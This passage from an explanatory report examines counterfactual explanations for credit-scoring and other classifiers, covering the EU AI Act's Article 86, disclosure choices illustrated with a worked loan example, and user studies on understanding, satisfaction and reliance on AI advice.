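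Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer (the organisation using the system, here the lender) must provide them. The right applies when the decision relies on the output of a high-risk system and has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

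Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. An amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk classification of credit-scoring systems to 2 December 2027. It did not change the date for Article 86, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that obligations the amendment does not address keep their original dates. Because the right under Article 86 depends on that classification, it probably has no practical effect on credit decisions before December 2027, though a court could read the two dates differently.

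Under the amendment, the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use on that date only if their design later changes significantly. A private lender that leaves its classifier unchanged might therefore never owe Ana an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.

### Choosing what to tell Ana

These laws leave the lender a choice among several true explanations. Each row below changes only the features it mentions.

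| Explanation | Result | Can Ana use it? |
|---|---|---|
| One missed payment instead of three | Approved | She cannot undo missed payments |
| Income of 60 thousand | Approved | Perhaps, if she finds a better-paid job |
| Income of 50 thousand and a loan of 10 thousand | Approved | Probably more easily |
| Unflagged postcode and a loan of 10 thousand | Approved | Only if she moves |
| Loan of 1 thousand | Refused | Yes, it saves her a useless application |

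If she wants to apply again, the third row is the most helpful. If she wants to contest the refusal, she needs to know about the postcode, even if she would never move to get a loan. The Court of Justice said the right is mainly meant to let people give their view and contest the decision, so a lender should not send only advice about reapplying.

None of these laws expressly requires the lender to suggest a change that Ana can make. If the lender does offer advice, it should say what has to stay the same, since Ana may ask for a larger loan if her income rises.

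The semifactual in the last row is useful because asking for less is an obvious next step after a refusal. It could also mislead her, since a smaller loan would help in combination with a higher income. A letter could avoid this by giving both facts:

> We used your income, the loan amount, your missed payments and your postcode. A higher income helps, while a larger loan, missed payments and your postcode count against you. A smaller loan would not have been enough by itself. We would have approved you with an income of 60 thousand, or with an income of 50 thousand and a loan of 10 thousand.

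The letter lists all the data and describes the effect of some variations, in language most people could follow. But it doesn't mention that an unflagged postcode and a smaller loan would have been enough, so Ana might have to ask about that.

### Whether the advice binds the lender

A counterfactual describes the classifier that made the decision, and the lender may have retrained it by the time Ana applies again. Paragraph 62 refers to what *would have* led to a different result in the past. Neither it nor the American notice commits the lender to approving a later application.

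Directive (EU) 2023/2225 prohibits a lender from cancelling a signed credit agreement, or changing it to the consumer's disadvantage, on the grounds that the lender assessed the consumer's creditworthiness incorrectly. This would protect Ana after she got a loan, but it would not oblige the lender to approve her at an income of 60 thousand.

A lender can date the explanation and warn that the rules may change. It could also promise: "If you apply within six months with an income of at least 60 thousand, a loan of at most 20 thousand and no further missed payments, we will approve you." The lender would then bear the risk of any change to the model. If the new model subtracted 1.2 points for each missed payment, as in the earlier retraining example, Ana would score −0.6 and the lender would have to approve her anyway. It could avoid this by asking for an income of 66 thousand from the start,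 but then some people would try to earn more than they needed to.

### Gaming the classifier

Lenders may worry that applicants will use explanations to get approved without becoming more likely to repay. If Ben learned that an unflagged postcode would have been enough, he could apply from a relative's address. His score would rise from −1 to 0, but his finances would be the same.

The lender can reduce this risk by checking addresses and incomes. The directive's protection against cancellation also does not cover consumers who knowingly gave false information. Some responses to an explanation are good for the lender, such as asking for a smaller loan, which leaves the applicant less to repay. The objection is most serious for features that are easy for people to change and hard for the lender to verify. Hiding such a feature makes it harder to exploit, but a lender should also consider whether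 it belongs in the model.

### Exposing the model or other people's data

Counterfactuals can also reveal the model to competitors. The four approved applications in the table all score exactly 0. Anyone who knew this, and knew that the classifier was linear, could compare them and recover the lender's whole rule:

1. An income of 60 thousand has the same effect as two fewer missed payments, so each missed payment is worth 10 thousand of income.
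2. An income of 60 thousand with a loan of 20 thousand scores the same as 50 with 10, so a thousand less in loan is worth a thousand more in income.
3. With a loan of 10 thousand, an income of 50 in a flagged postcode scores the same as 40 in an unflagged one, so the flag is worth 10 thousand of income.

Giving Ana more options therefore makes the model harder to keep secret. To protect the model, the lender can round its figures upwards or offer fewer options. A neural network would be much harder to reconstruct from a few answers than this one.

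A lender cannot refuse all explanation by citing a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

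The same procedure protects other people's data, such as any that the expert's list of scores would have revealed to CK. Factual explanations reveal such data most directly. If the lender cites Ben's case, Ana learns his income, the size of his loan and his payment record. If few people applied, she might recognise him even without his name. Counterfactuals retrieved from past cases, such as Fay's, have the same problem. A counterfactual calculated from the lender's formula is more suitable for a letter because it does not reproduce anyone's record.

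### Selective disclosure

A lender can mislead people by choosing which true explanations to give them. Any one of four changes would have gotten Ben approved. Distances use the scaled sum from the section on counterfactuals.

| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| Income of 50 thousand | 0.5 |
| Loan of 10 thousand | 1 |
| One missed payment | 1 |
| Unflagged postcode | 2 |

A lender that didn't want to discuss postcodes could tell Ben about his income instead, and defend this by pointing out that the income change was the closest counterfactual. Nobody could tell from the letter whether the lender had chosen the distance measure to avoid mentioning postcodes.

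*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines how well outsiders can detect cherry-picking when they have full, partial or no access to the procedure that generates explanations. It finds that detection is very limited in practice, and that cherry-picking can be hard to recognise even with full access. In its experiments, ordinary variation between valid counterfactuals often affected their distance, plausibility and sparsity more than cherry-picking did. Checking the quality of explanations is therefore unlikely to expose a lender that selects them to suit itself.

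Fixing the selection method in advance and using it for everyone would help, but a fixed method can still hide a feature. Changing the postcode adds four times as much to the scaled sum per point as raising income does, so the closest counterfactual will rarely include a change of postcode. The lender should therefore also name every feature it used, as paragraph 61 seems to require, and answer questions about any of them. Giving Ben all four counterfactuals would be more complete, but would also reveal the lender's whole rule to anyone who knew the classifier was linear.

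## Do explanations help people understand the classifier?

The letter suggested for Ana is accurate, but that does not guarantee that she would understand it. Researchers test understanding in three main ways:

- **Forward simulation.** A person predicts the classifier's decision on a new input. For example, Ana might have to say whether Dan, who earns 39 thousand and missed one payment, got his loan.
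- **Finding a change.** A person alters an input so that the classifier decides differently.
- **Satisfaction or preference.** A person rates an explanation, or picks the better of two.

A researcher can check a person's prediction or proposed change by querying the classifier, but a satisfaction rating has no right answer. Suppose Ana learns only that having one missed payment instead of three would have been enough for her to be approved. She might find this explanation clear and helpful, yet wrongly predict that Dan was approved.

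Few developers of counterfactual methods have run any of these tests. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) surveyed 100 methods in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* and found that developers had tested only 21% on users. Only 7% had user tests of the method's specific properties. Some later papers, including one by Röber and colleagues, give 7% as the share with any user test. Many of the existing tests had few participants or used unsuitable statistics.

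### Predicting who is over the alcohol limit

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, gave 127 people a simulated app that judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive. The app uses five features: units of alcohol, body weight, time spent drinking, sex, and whether the person has eaten. Participants first judged 40 cases. After each one they saw the app's decision, in one of three forms:

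- The counterfactual group learned, for example, that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4.
- The causal group read that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units.
- The control group read only that John was over the limit.

They then judged 40 new cases with no feedback or explanations. Over both phases, the counterfactual group predicted 63.6% of the app's decisions correctly, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant (p = 0.003). That difference is about two more correct answers in every 40, on a task where half the cases were over the limit.

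A counterfactual gives people new information, a value that leads to the other decision, while the causal explanation repeats a value they can already see. This may be why the counterfactual group did slightly better than the causal group, though the difference was not significant.

Whichever explanation they saw, people got better between the two phases at judging cases by sex and by whether the person had eaten, but not by units, weight or drinking time. The first two features each had two possible values, while weight had 36 and drinking time had 60, so features with more values may be harder to learn. If so, people would learn the effect of the lender's postcode flag more easily than the effect of income.

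Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, which used a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. Some participants saw rules and others saw examples, both explaining why the app had given one piece of advice instead of another. Neither group predicted the app's advice better than people who saw no explanation. The rules did help people identify the feature that had decided a case, and people who saw them felt that they understood the system better. These results are compatible because people can know which feature decided a case without knowing the threshold at which the advice changes.

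### Estimating house prices with intervals

Röber and colleagues tested the interval explanations described earlier, which give a range for each feature instead of a single value. They asked 236 people, recruited online, to estimate Dutch house prices with the help of a model that used ten features. The model was a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. Because it predicted a price and not a class, the counterfactuals showed what would lower the price by €50,000 instead of what would reverse a decision.

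Each participant belonged to one of four groups. One group saw no explanations, and the others saw SHAP contributions, point counterfactuals (one new value per feature) or interval counterfactuals. The experiment had three parts:

1. For 20 houses, participants saw the features, the model's prediction and any explanation, and then estimated the true price.
2. For another 20 houses, they saw only the features. They estimated both the true price and the model's prediction, and then saw the answers and any explanation.
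3. For 30 more houses, they chose whether the model or they themselves would estimate the price. Three of the ten features were hidden for half of these houses.

The table compares each kind of explanation with no explanation.

| Test | Intervals | Point counterfactuals | SHAP contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the price with the prediction visible | Smaller errors (p < 0.05) | No significant difference (p = 0.079) | No significant difference (p = 0.163) |
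| Estimating the price from the features alone | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Predicting the model's output | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Choosing the model, all features visible | More often (p < 0.01) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Choosing the model, some features hidden | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

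No kind of explanation significantly outperformed another, so Röber and colleagues' conclusion that intervals are superior is too strong. In the first part, intervals reduced error by an estimated 0.16 on a standardised scale, point counterfactuals by 0.12 and SHAP by 0.10. These estimates are close together, and only the one for intervals passed the usual cut-off for significance.

The first part is also a weak test of understanding, because participants could see the model's prediction and do fairly well by copying it. The second part tested forward simulation directly by asking participants to predict the model's output, and no explanation helped them do this.

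The result on reliance is clearer. With all the features visible, people who had seen intervals chose the model more often than people who had seen no explanations. This was probably sensible, since participants in every group tended to make larger errors on their own than when they followed the model. But the model's accuracy was the same throughout, so we can't tell from this experiment whether intervals would lead people to follow a bad model. With some features hidden, every group chose the model most of the time.

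Men made larger errors than women and chose the model less often. Differences in age, education and experience with AI did not account for this. The experiment was not designed to study gender, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### Rules, weights and memory

Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested forward simulation with 340 people, who predicted how a neural network would classify either wines or mushrooms from six features. One group studied a small decision tree (rules), another studied the weights of a linear formula, and a third saw a mixture of the two. These explanations were global and agreed with the network on 90% of the cases in the experiment. Participants made 40 predictions, some with the explanation on the screen and some from memory.

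Rules helped while people could see them. Accuracy fell from 78.7% with the rules visible to 63.9% without them for mushrooms, and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wines. People who had studied weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in front of them. When both groups worked from memory on wines, those who had studied weights were more accurate than those who had studied rules (72.3% against 63.9%). On mushrooms, where the features relate to the classes less linearly, people were more accurate with visible rules than with visible weights (78.7% against 65.6%).

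Interviews with 24 students suggest why weights are easier to remember than trees. Many students ignored the exact numbers and remembered only which features pushed the decision each way. Someone using a tree has to recall each feature, its threshold and the next branch. Ana would probably remember "missed payments count heavily against you" longer than a tree that tests whether her income is below 55 thousand and then whether she has missed at least two payments.

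Every group in the experiment saw explanations, so the results cannot show how much people learned from the explanations and how much from feedback on their predictions. Another 300 people, nearly half of those who took a short comprehension test at the start, failed it and did not take part. The results therefore describe only people who could already read these explanations.

### Predicting decisions about images

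Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, tested counterfactual images on 118 people, few of whom had medical experience. The classifier detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. One group could move a slider that gradually turned each X-ray into a version that the classifier put in the other class. For the other two groups, the slider revealed a heat map. One group's heat maps were made by LIME and the other's by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a network's output back to the pixels. All participants predicted the classifier's decisions on 12 X-rays, six of which it had misclassified.

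The counterfactual group predicted more accurately than either heat-map group, by about 1.5 standard deviations. Its members also gave better descriptions of what the classifier looked for, mentioning cloudy areas in the lungs more often. Pneumonia appears on an X-ray as cloudiness, a kind of feature that an altered image shows better than a heat map.

Part of this advantage may come from the test itself, because a counterfactual can reveal the decision it explains. If moving the slider makes the lungs clearer, and the altered image belongs to the other class, the classifier must have classified the original as pneumonia. Similarly, anyone who reads "if only Ana had missed fewer payments, the decision would have been different" can work out that the lender refused her. Participants still had to know what the cloudiness meant, so the test measured some understanding. It did not show whether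 they could predict decisions once the altered images were removed. The study also had no group without explanations.

Two years later, Mertes and colleagues did include such a group when they tested alterfactual images, in which only irrelevant features change. The classifier distinguished ankle boots from sneakers. A counterfactual image might remove the shaft of a boot, while an alterfactual one might change the shoe's colour. The 131 participants, aged 18 to 29, saw counterfactual images, alterfactual images, both or neither. They predicted the classifier's decisions on eight shoes, four of which it had misclassified.

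People who saw alterfactual images predicted the classifier's decisions better than people who saw no explanations, by 0.79 standard deviations. For people who saw both alterfactuals and counterfactuals, the difference was 0.97 standard deviations. Both groups also did better than people who saw only counterfactuals, who did not do significantly better than people who saw no explanations. Adding counterfactuals to alterfactuals did not significantly improve predictions either.

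The same participants then rated how relevant four features were to the classifier, and the groups' ratings did not differ. People with no explanations already did well, probably because they knew that colour does not distinguish a boot from a sneaker. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, with an invented classifier and numerical features, alterfactuals instead helped people recognise which features were relevant but had little effect on their predictions. Alterfactuals may therefore teach people which features are irrelevant mainly when they could not have guessed this beforehand.

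### Why the results differ

The experiments on forward simulation differ in several ways that could explain their conflicting results.

| Experiment | What people predicted | Explanation visible while predicting | Compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Over or under the limit | No | Counterfactuals better, causal explanations not |
| Röber and colleagues | A price | No | No difference |
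| Bin Rawshan and colleagues | One of two classes | In some trials | No such group |
| Mertes and colleagues, X-rays | Pneumonia or healthy | Yes | No such group |
| Mertes and colleagues, shoes | Boot or sneaker | Yes | Alterfactuals better, counterfactuals not |

The largest effects came from the two image experiments, where people could study the explanation of each decision while predicting it. When people had to apply what they had learned to new cases, the gains were small or absent.

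Predicting a price is also harder than predicting a class. To predict whether the classifier approves a loan, a person only needs to know which side of the decision boundary the application is on. A price depends on the exact combination of all ten features, and knowing what would lower one house's price by €50,000 doesn't help much in predicting the price of another. The alcohol experiment had only five features, and the test questions specified which of them to consider.

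Motivation may also have played a part. Participants in the house-price experiment received £1.50 and a chance of a £50 gift card for about 25 minutes of demanding work, and Röber and colleagues acknowledge that some may have lacked the motivation to concentrate. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

### Finding a change that alters the decision

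The participants in the experiment on rules and weights also had 40 attempts at changing the network's decision by adjusting a single feature. They were much worse at this than at predicting its decisions, which fits earlier findings, cited by Warren and colleagues, that people find it harder to reason about changes to an input than to predict a decision from it. On wines, people who had studied weights succeeded in 43.6% of attempts, compared with 26.8% for people who had studied rules. On mushrooms, there was no significant difference between the groups.

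The threshold in a rule belongs to the simplified tree and not to the network, so crossing it may not change the network's decision. For example, the tree that LORE produced for Ana refuses people who earn less than 55 thousand and have missed at least two payments. Someone who trusted this rule would raise Ana's income to 55 thousand, but the real classifier would still refuse her, with a score of 5.5 − 2 − 3 − 1 = −0.5. People who had studied rules made smaller changes than people who had studied weights, and in simulations of users by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, going further past the threshold succeeded more often.

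Many people also took a shortcut by repeating a change they had tried before. Changing income to 60 thousand, for example, would get Ana approved but would fail for an applicant with four missed payments. In a model of human reasoning that Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted to the results, this shortcut accounted for about 43% of the attempts by people who had studied rules.

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) studied how people learn to find good inputs over time. The researchers asked 100 people to play a game about feeding aliens in a zoo. Players chose amounts of five plants, and a decision tree predicted how fast the aliens would multiply. Plant 2 increased the growth rate only when combined with either one or two portions of plant 4 or at least four portions of plant 5. The other two plants had no effect.

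After every second feeding, players saw what they could have chosen for a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactual, and the other saw a plausible one, which here meant a combination of plants from the training data. The group with the closest counterfactuals did better, although Kuhl and colleagues had expected the plausible ones to teach people more because they give a better picture of the data. In a separate experiment with the same game, closest counterfactuals also helped more than no explanation.

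Kuhl and colleagues suggest that people find an alternative more plausible when it is similar to what they did. Another likely reason is that a real case often differs from the original in ways that do not matter. Suppose the lender shows Ana an approved applicant who earned 55 thousand, asked for 12 thousand and missed two payments, with a flagged postcode. That applicant's score is 5.5 − 1.2 − 2 − 1 = 1.3. The smaller loan was unnecessary, because the other two changes alone give a score of 0.5, but Ana cannot tell this from the example. The statement "An income of 60 thousand would have been enough" changes only her income.

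Plausibility still matters for advice. Players in the game could choose any combination of plants, so they could act on every counterfactual, but a refused applicant cannot change their circumstances so freely.

### Satisfaction and performance

People's ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to how much it helps them. In the alcohol experiment, average satisfaction was 27.8 out of 40 for counterfactuals, 25.9 for the bare statement of the decision and 22.8 for causal explanations. People were significantly less satisfied with causal explanations than with counterfactuals, although the two groups' predictions were about equally accurate. Trust ratings followed the same order.

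In other experiments, people's ratings of an explanation did not match how much they learned from it. In the alien game, people learned more from the closest counterfactuals than from the plausible ones, but the two groups gave similar ratings. The two groups that saw alterfactual images of shoes predicted better than the counterfactual group, but all three were about equally satisfied. In van der Waa's experiment, people who saw rules felt they understood more but predicted no better. In the X-ray experiment, however, the counterfactual group was both more accurate and more satisfied than the two heat-map groups.

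People's preferences can also conflict with developers' goals. Developers design many methods to change as few features as possible, but Keane and colleagues describe a series of tests at the University of Ulm in which people rated counterfactuals with two or three changes much better than those with one.

The kind of explanation people prefer also depends on their goal. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) showed 17 people explanations of a smart home that follows fixed rules, such as when to turn on a lamp. People preferred causal explanations when they were short of time and counterfactual ones when they wanted to fix a problem. Although the smart home is not a trained classifier, applicants may likewise prefer a causal explanation when they want to know quickly what happened and a counterfactual one when they want to apply again.

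### What makes a counterfactual satisfying

In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) examined which qualities of an explanation are associated with satisfaction. They analysed ratings that 206 people had given to 30 counterfactuals, leaving out the 10 people who failed quality checks. In one counterfactual, a woman would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. Each person rated overall satisfaction and seven qualities. The table shows how much predicted satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 6, changes when one rating rises by a point and the others stay the same.

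| Quality | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Trust (belief that the change would work) | +0.36 |
| Feasibility | +0.36 |
| Completeness | +0.17 |
| Complexity | +0.08 |
| Consistency | +0.07 |
| Fairness | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Understandability | −0.07 |

Together the seven ratings account for about three quarters of the variation in satisfaction. Without trust and feasibility, the other five still account for 58%, because the ratings overlap heavily. People seem to form a general impression of an explanation and let it influence every score. This makes the individual figures hard to interpret. For example, the negative figure for understandability does not mean that people dislike clear explanations. Participants rated only whether they understood the wording, and most gave high ratings.

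People with medical training or experience in machine learning rated the explanations differently from others, so a developer should test explanations on the people who will use them.

A bigger limitation is that raters judged whether a change *seemed* likely to work. Suppose the lender told Ana that an income of 50 thousand would have been enough. This is false, because her score would still be −1. But she might find it more feasible than 60 thousand and just as believable, so she would probably be more satisfied with it. A method that maximised satisfaction could therefore learn to produce attractive but false explanations, unless the developer also checked their validity.

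### Preferences for semifactuals

Semifactuals have had far fewer user tests than counterfactuals, and most of those tests measure only people's preferences. According to Aryal and Keane, Kenny and Huang argued that semifactuals are more useful after a good outcome and counterfactuals after a bad one, and their user tests supported this.

Aryal and Keane adapted that design for two tests of their own method, each with 15 people. Every participant read 32 loan scenarios, half approvals and half refusals, and chose which of two semifactuals would be more useful to the customer.

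In one test, people chose between a plain semifactual and one that also named the hidden feature, with a phrase such as "as you have a fair credit score". They preferred the one that named the feature 69% of the time for approvals and 80% for refusals. In the other test, neither semifactual named a hidden feature. People chose between one that the method rated highly and one that it rated poorly, and they preferred the highly rated one 69% of the time for approvals and 81% for refusals.

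Aryal and Keane suggest that people in the second test may have sensed that another feature was affecting the decision. A simpler explanation is that the highly rated semifactuals also made larger changes to the key feature. "Even if you had asked for 1 thousand" is more striking than "even if you had asked for 15 thousand", and people could prefer it for that reason alone.

The samples are also effectively smaller than the statistics imply. Fifteen people who each judge 16 refusals make 240 choices, and the reported significance (p < 0.0001) appears to treat those choices as independent. But one person's choices tend to resemble each other. If 11 of the 15 always preferred the longer explanation and the other four always preferred the shorter one, the longer one would be chosen 73% of the time, which looks decisive. Yet if each person's preference were decided by a coin toss, at least 11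 of the 15 would favour the longer one about 6% of the time.

Nobody in these tests had to predict a decision, so even a much larger sample would show only which explanations people like. Ana might well prefer "Even if you had asked for only 1 thousand, we would have refused you, because of your income" to the same sentence without the reason. She might then predict that the lender also refused Fay, who has the same income and asked for 20 thousand. But the classifier approved Fay, who had missed only one payment.

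## Do explanations improve people's decisions?

Many classifiers only advise a person who makes the final decision. Suppose a loan officer sees a classifier's recommendation for each application and can follow or overrule it. A good explanation should lead to appropriate reliance, which means following the classifier when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

| | Officer follows | Officer overrules |
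|---|---|---|
| Classifier is right | Appropriate | Under-reliance |
| Classifier is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate |

If there are only two possible decisions, the officer's accuracy is

p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

where p is the share of cases the classifier gets right, a is the share of its right recommendations that the officer follows, and b is the share of its wrong ones that the officer follows. Suppose the classifier is right about 80 of 100 applications, and the officer follows 95% of its right recommendations and 20% of its wrong ones. She makes 76 + 16 = 92 correct decisions. If a convincing explanation then leads her to follow every recommendation, she makes only 80. Her trust has increased and her decisions have become worse, because she no longer catches the classifier's mistakes.

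An increase in reliance, such as the one Röber and colleagues found with interval explanations, is therefore hard to judge by itself. A better experiment includes cases the classifier gets wrong and measures a and b separately.

### Four kinds of explanation in a loan task

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to approve or refuse loans. One group decided alone. Another saw the classifier's recommendation, its confidence in that recommendation and its overall accuracy. The other four groups saw all this and one kind of explanation:

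- the three most similar past applicants, with the classifier's decision on each
- SHAP contributions
- a rule from Anchors
- three counterfactuals from DiCE

After eight practice cases with feedback, participants decided eight more and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. They read that the classifier was 83% accurate, which was its accuracy on the test data, but Cau and Spano chose the eight cases so that it classified only five correctly.

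Cau and Spano had predicted that SHAP would help most, but it did not significantly improve accuracy (p = 0.035). They had set the significance threshold at 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses. Counterfactuals came closer to the threshold but also missed it (p = 0.015).

An unplanned analysis then took into account whether the classifier was right. Cau and Spano conclude from it that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow correct recommendations, but their figures seem to fit better with counterfactuals helping people overrule wrong ones. Counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87, but this effect was 0.84 smaller when the classifier was right. If wrong recommendations were the baseline in this analysis, as the figures suggest, counterfactuals more than doubled the odds of a correct decision when the classifier was wrong and made little difference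 when it was right.

Ben's refusal suggests how this could happen. An officer has a reason to doubt the recommendation if told that Ben would have been approved with an unflagged postcode, but not if shown only a similar refused applicant. In the experiment, the similar cases had no measurable effect, even though their layout was almost the same as that of the counterfactuals.

Participants who saw counterfactuals rated the classifier's recommendation, confidence and accuracy as less clear than did people who saw the same information without an explanation. They also rated the counterfactuals as less clear than SHAP contributions.

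The classifier's stated confidence affected people's decisions strongly. The table covers everyone who saw recommendations, with or without explanations.

| Recommendation | Cases | People who followed it | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, high confidence | 2 | 88% | 88% |
| Right, low confidence | 3 | 57% | 57% |
| Wrong, low confidence | 1 | 72% | 28% |
| Wrong, high confidence | 2 | 79% | 21% |

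On average, participants followed 69% of the classifier's correct recommendations and 77% of its wrong ones. They made the correct decision 52% of the time, but would have been correct 62.5% of the time if they had always followed the classifier. There were only eight cases, so a few unusual applications could account for much of this result, but these participants clearly could not tell good advice from bad.

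### Expecting the classifier to be wrong

*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (Chae, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people use explanations differently when they expect mistakes. The study used predictive process monitoring, which forecasts how a case moving through an organisation's procedures will end, and its cases were loan applications at a Dutch financial institution. About half of the 179 participants read that the model was 96% accurate, and the rest read that it was 63% accurate. They all saw predictions from the same model, which was 85% accurate.

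Each participant judged four applications, two of which the model got wrong. They decided once after seeing the prediction and again after seeing an explanation. The table shows the average number of correct decisions out of four.

| Stated accuracy | Explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | Feature contributions (LIME) | 2.14 | 2.21 |
| 96% | Rules (Anchors) | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| 96% | Counterfactuals (DiCE) | 1.70 | 1.85 |
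| 63% | Feature contributions (LIME) | 2.13 | 2.45 |
| 63% | Rules (Anchors) | 2.39 | 2.52 |
| 63% | Counterfactuals (DiCE) | 2.39 | 2.84 |

Only the improvement in the last row was significant (p = 0.002). Chae and colleagues suggest that people who doubted the model studied the explanations more critically. Ratings again did not match performance, since people were most satisfied with rules and least with counterfactuals.

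The figures in the last row seem to conflict with another average that Chae and colleagues report. After seeing the counterfactuals, this group agreed with an average of 3.48 of the four predictions. Only two predictions were right, so these people must have followed at least 1.48 wrong ones on average. They could therefore have made at most 2.52 correct decisions on average, not 2.84. Either one of the averages is wrong or the researchers measured agreement in a way they do not describe.

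The experiment also had no group that decided twice without an explanation, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. The people who saw rules also took a second look and improved less, but Chae and colleagues did not test whether the improvement differed between kinds of explanation.

### Clinicians and wrong advice

Lee and Chew, in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, tested counterfactuals with seven therapists and ten students with no experience of stroke rehabilitation. Participants watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth and scored the quality of the movement. They then saw a neural network's score with an explanation, and could change their own score. In one condition, the explanation was a chart of the three most important features according to SHAP. The other added counterfactuals,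 which described how the movement would have to differ for the network to give another score.

The network was wrong about five of the eight cases in each condition. Adding counterfactuals led to 29 more correct decisions out of 136. The table shows how many fewer network scores people accepted with counterfactuals than without.

| Participants | Right scores | Wrong scores |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 6 fewer of 21 (29%) | 11 fewer of 35 (31%) |
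| Students | 4 fewer of 30 (13%) | 28 fewer of 50 (56%) |

The students became better at distinguishing right scores from wrong ones. The therapists mostly became more sceptical of everything, which helped them only because the network was usually wrong. If it had been right in 90 of 100 cases and they had reacted in the same way, they would have lost about 26 correct decisions and gained three, though they would probably have been less sceptical of a better network.

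Average trust fell from 74 to 45 out of 100 when participants saw counterfactuals. Lee and Chew point out that 45 is closer to the network's accuracy of 37.5%. But a person can have the right amount of trust overall and still follow the wrong recommendations, so average trust is weak evidence of how good individual decisions were. Counterfactuals also added 18 seconds to each decision. The results are tentative because the study had only 17 participants.

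Most other tests with clinicians used heat maps or written explanations, which often had little effect beyond that of the recommendation itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found that explanations did not make people significantly more likely to follow a recommendation. Some participants thought the features the AI listed made no medical sense.

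Explanations also did little to protect people from wrong advice. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), about half of the physicians trusted incorrect diagnoses across the explanation methods. The best method, a box around the suspicious area with a written report, led to false diagnoses in 32% of cases and partly false ones in another 20%. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports a similar failure in personnel selection.

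Fluent explanations may increase over-reliance on AI advice. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that written explanations caused severe over-reliance among clinicians, although they could help when combined with heat maps. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that in skin diagnosis experiments, explanations made lay people more likely to accept the AI's advice uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice.

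One remedy for over-reliance is to give people reasons why the classifier might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which such "counter-explanations" reduced over-reliance compared with explanations that only supported the prediction. It proposes showing counter-explanations when a person's trust is high, so that people who already doubt the classifier do not become too sceptical. An ordinary counterfactual can work as a counter-explanation if the change it describes seems a poor reason for a different decision.

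### Noticing an unfair classifier

Detecting bias is a harder test, because the person has to notice a pattern across decisions. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted Black men would fail the American bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, but only because most candidates pass. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate.

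In the experiment, 83 people judged whether eight candidates would pass. One group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third group saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's features and profiles of similar candidates. All the information was accurate, but Correll and colleagues deliberately chose information that was useless for judging fairness.

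People who saw all the information followed the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the others. They also trusted it more than the group with the least information did. In that group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a higher rate than in either other group. None of the 83 participants worked out the whole rule.

A factual explanation can hide a model's bias. The profiles of similar candidates showed the candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions, so people could not see that the model had predicted every Black man would fail. A lender would mislead Ana in the same way if it told her that a similar borrower had defaulted, when she wanted to know whether it had refused similar applicants.

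People notice a model's unfairness more when the explanation displays the unfair feature clearly. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), Kaufman, Endres and colleagues showed people a loan model that favoured men. Each participant saw seven decisions, including a comparison of a man and a woman who differed only in sex but received different recommendations. The table gives average scores for 438 people, who each saw one kind of display.

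| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP, stacked bars | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP, single bar | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 (a table of contributions) | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
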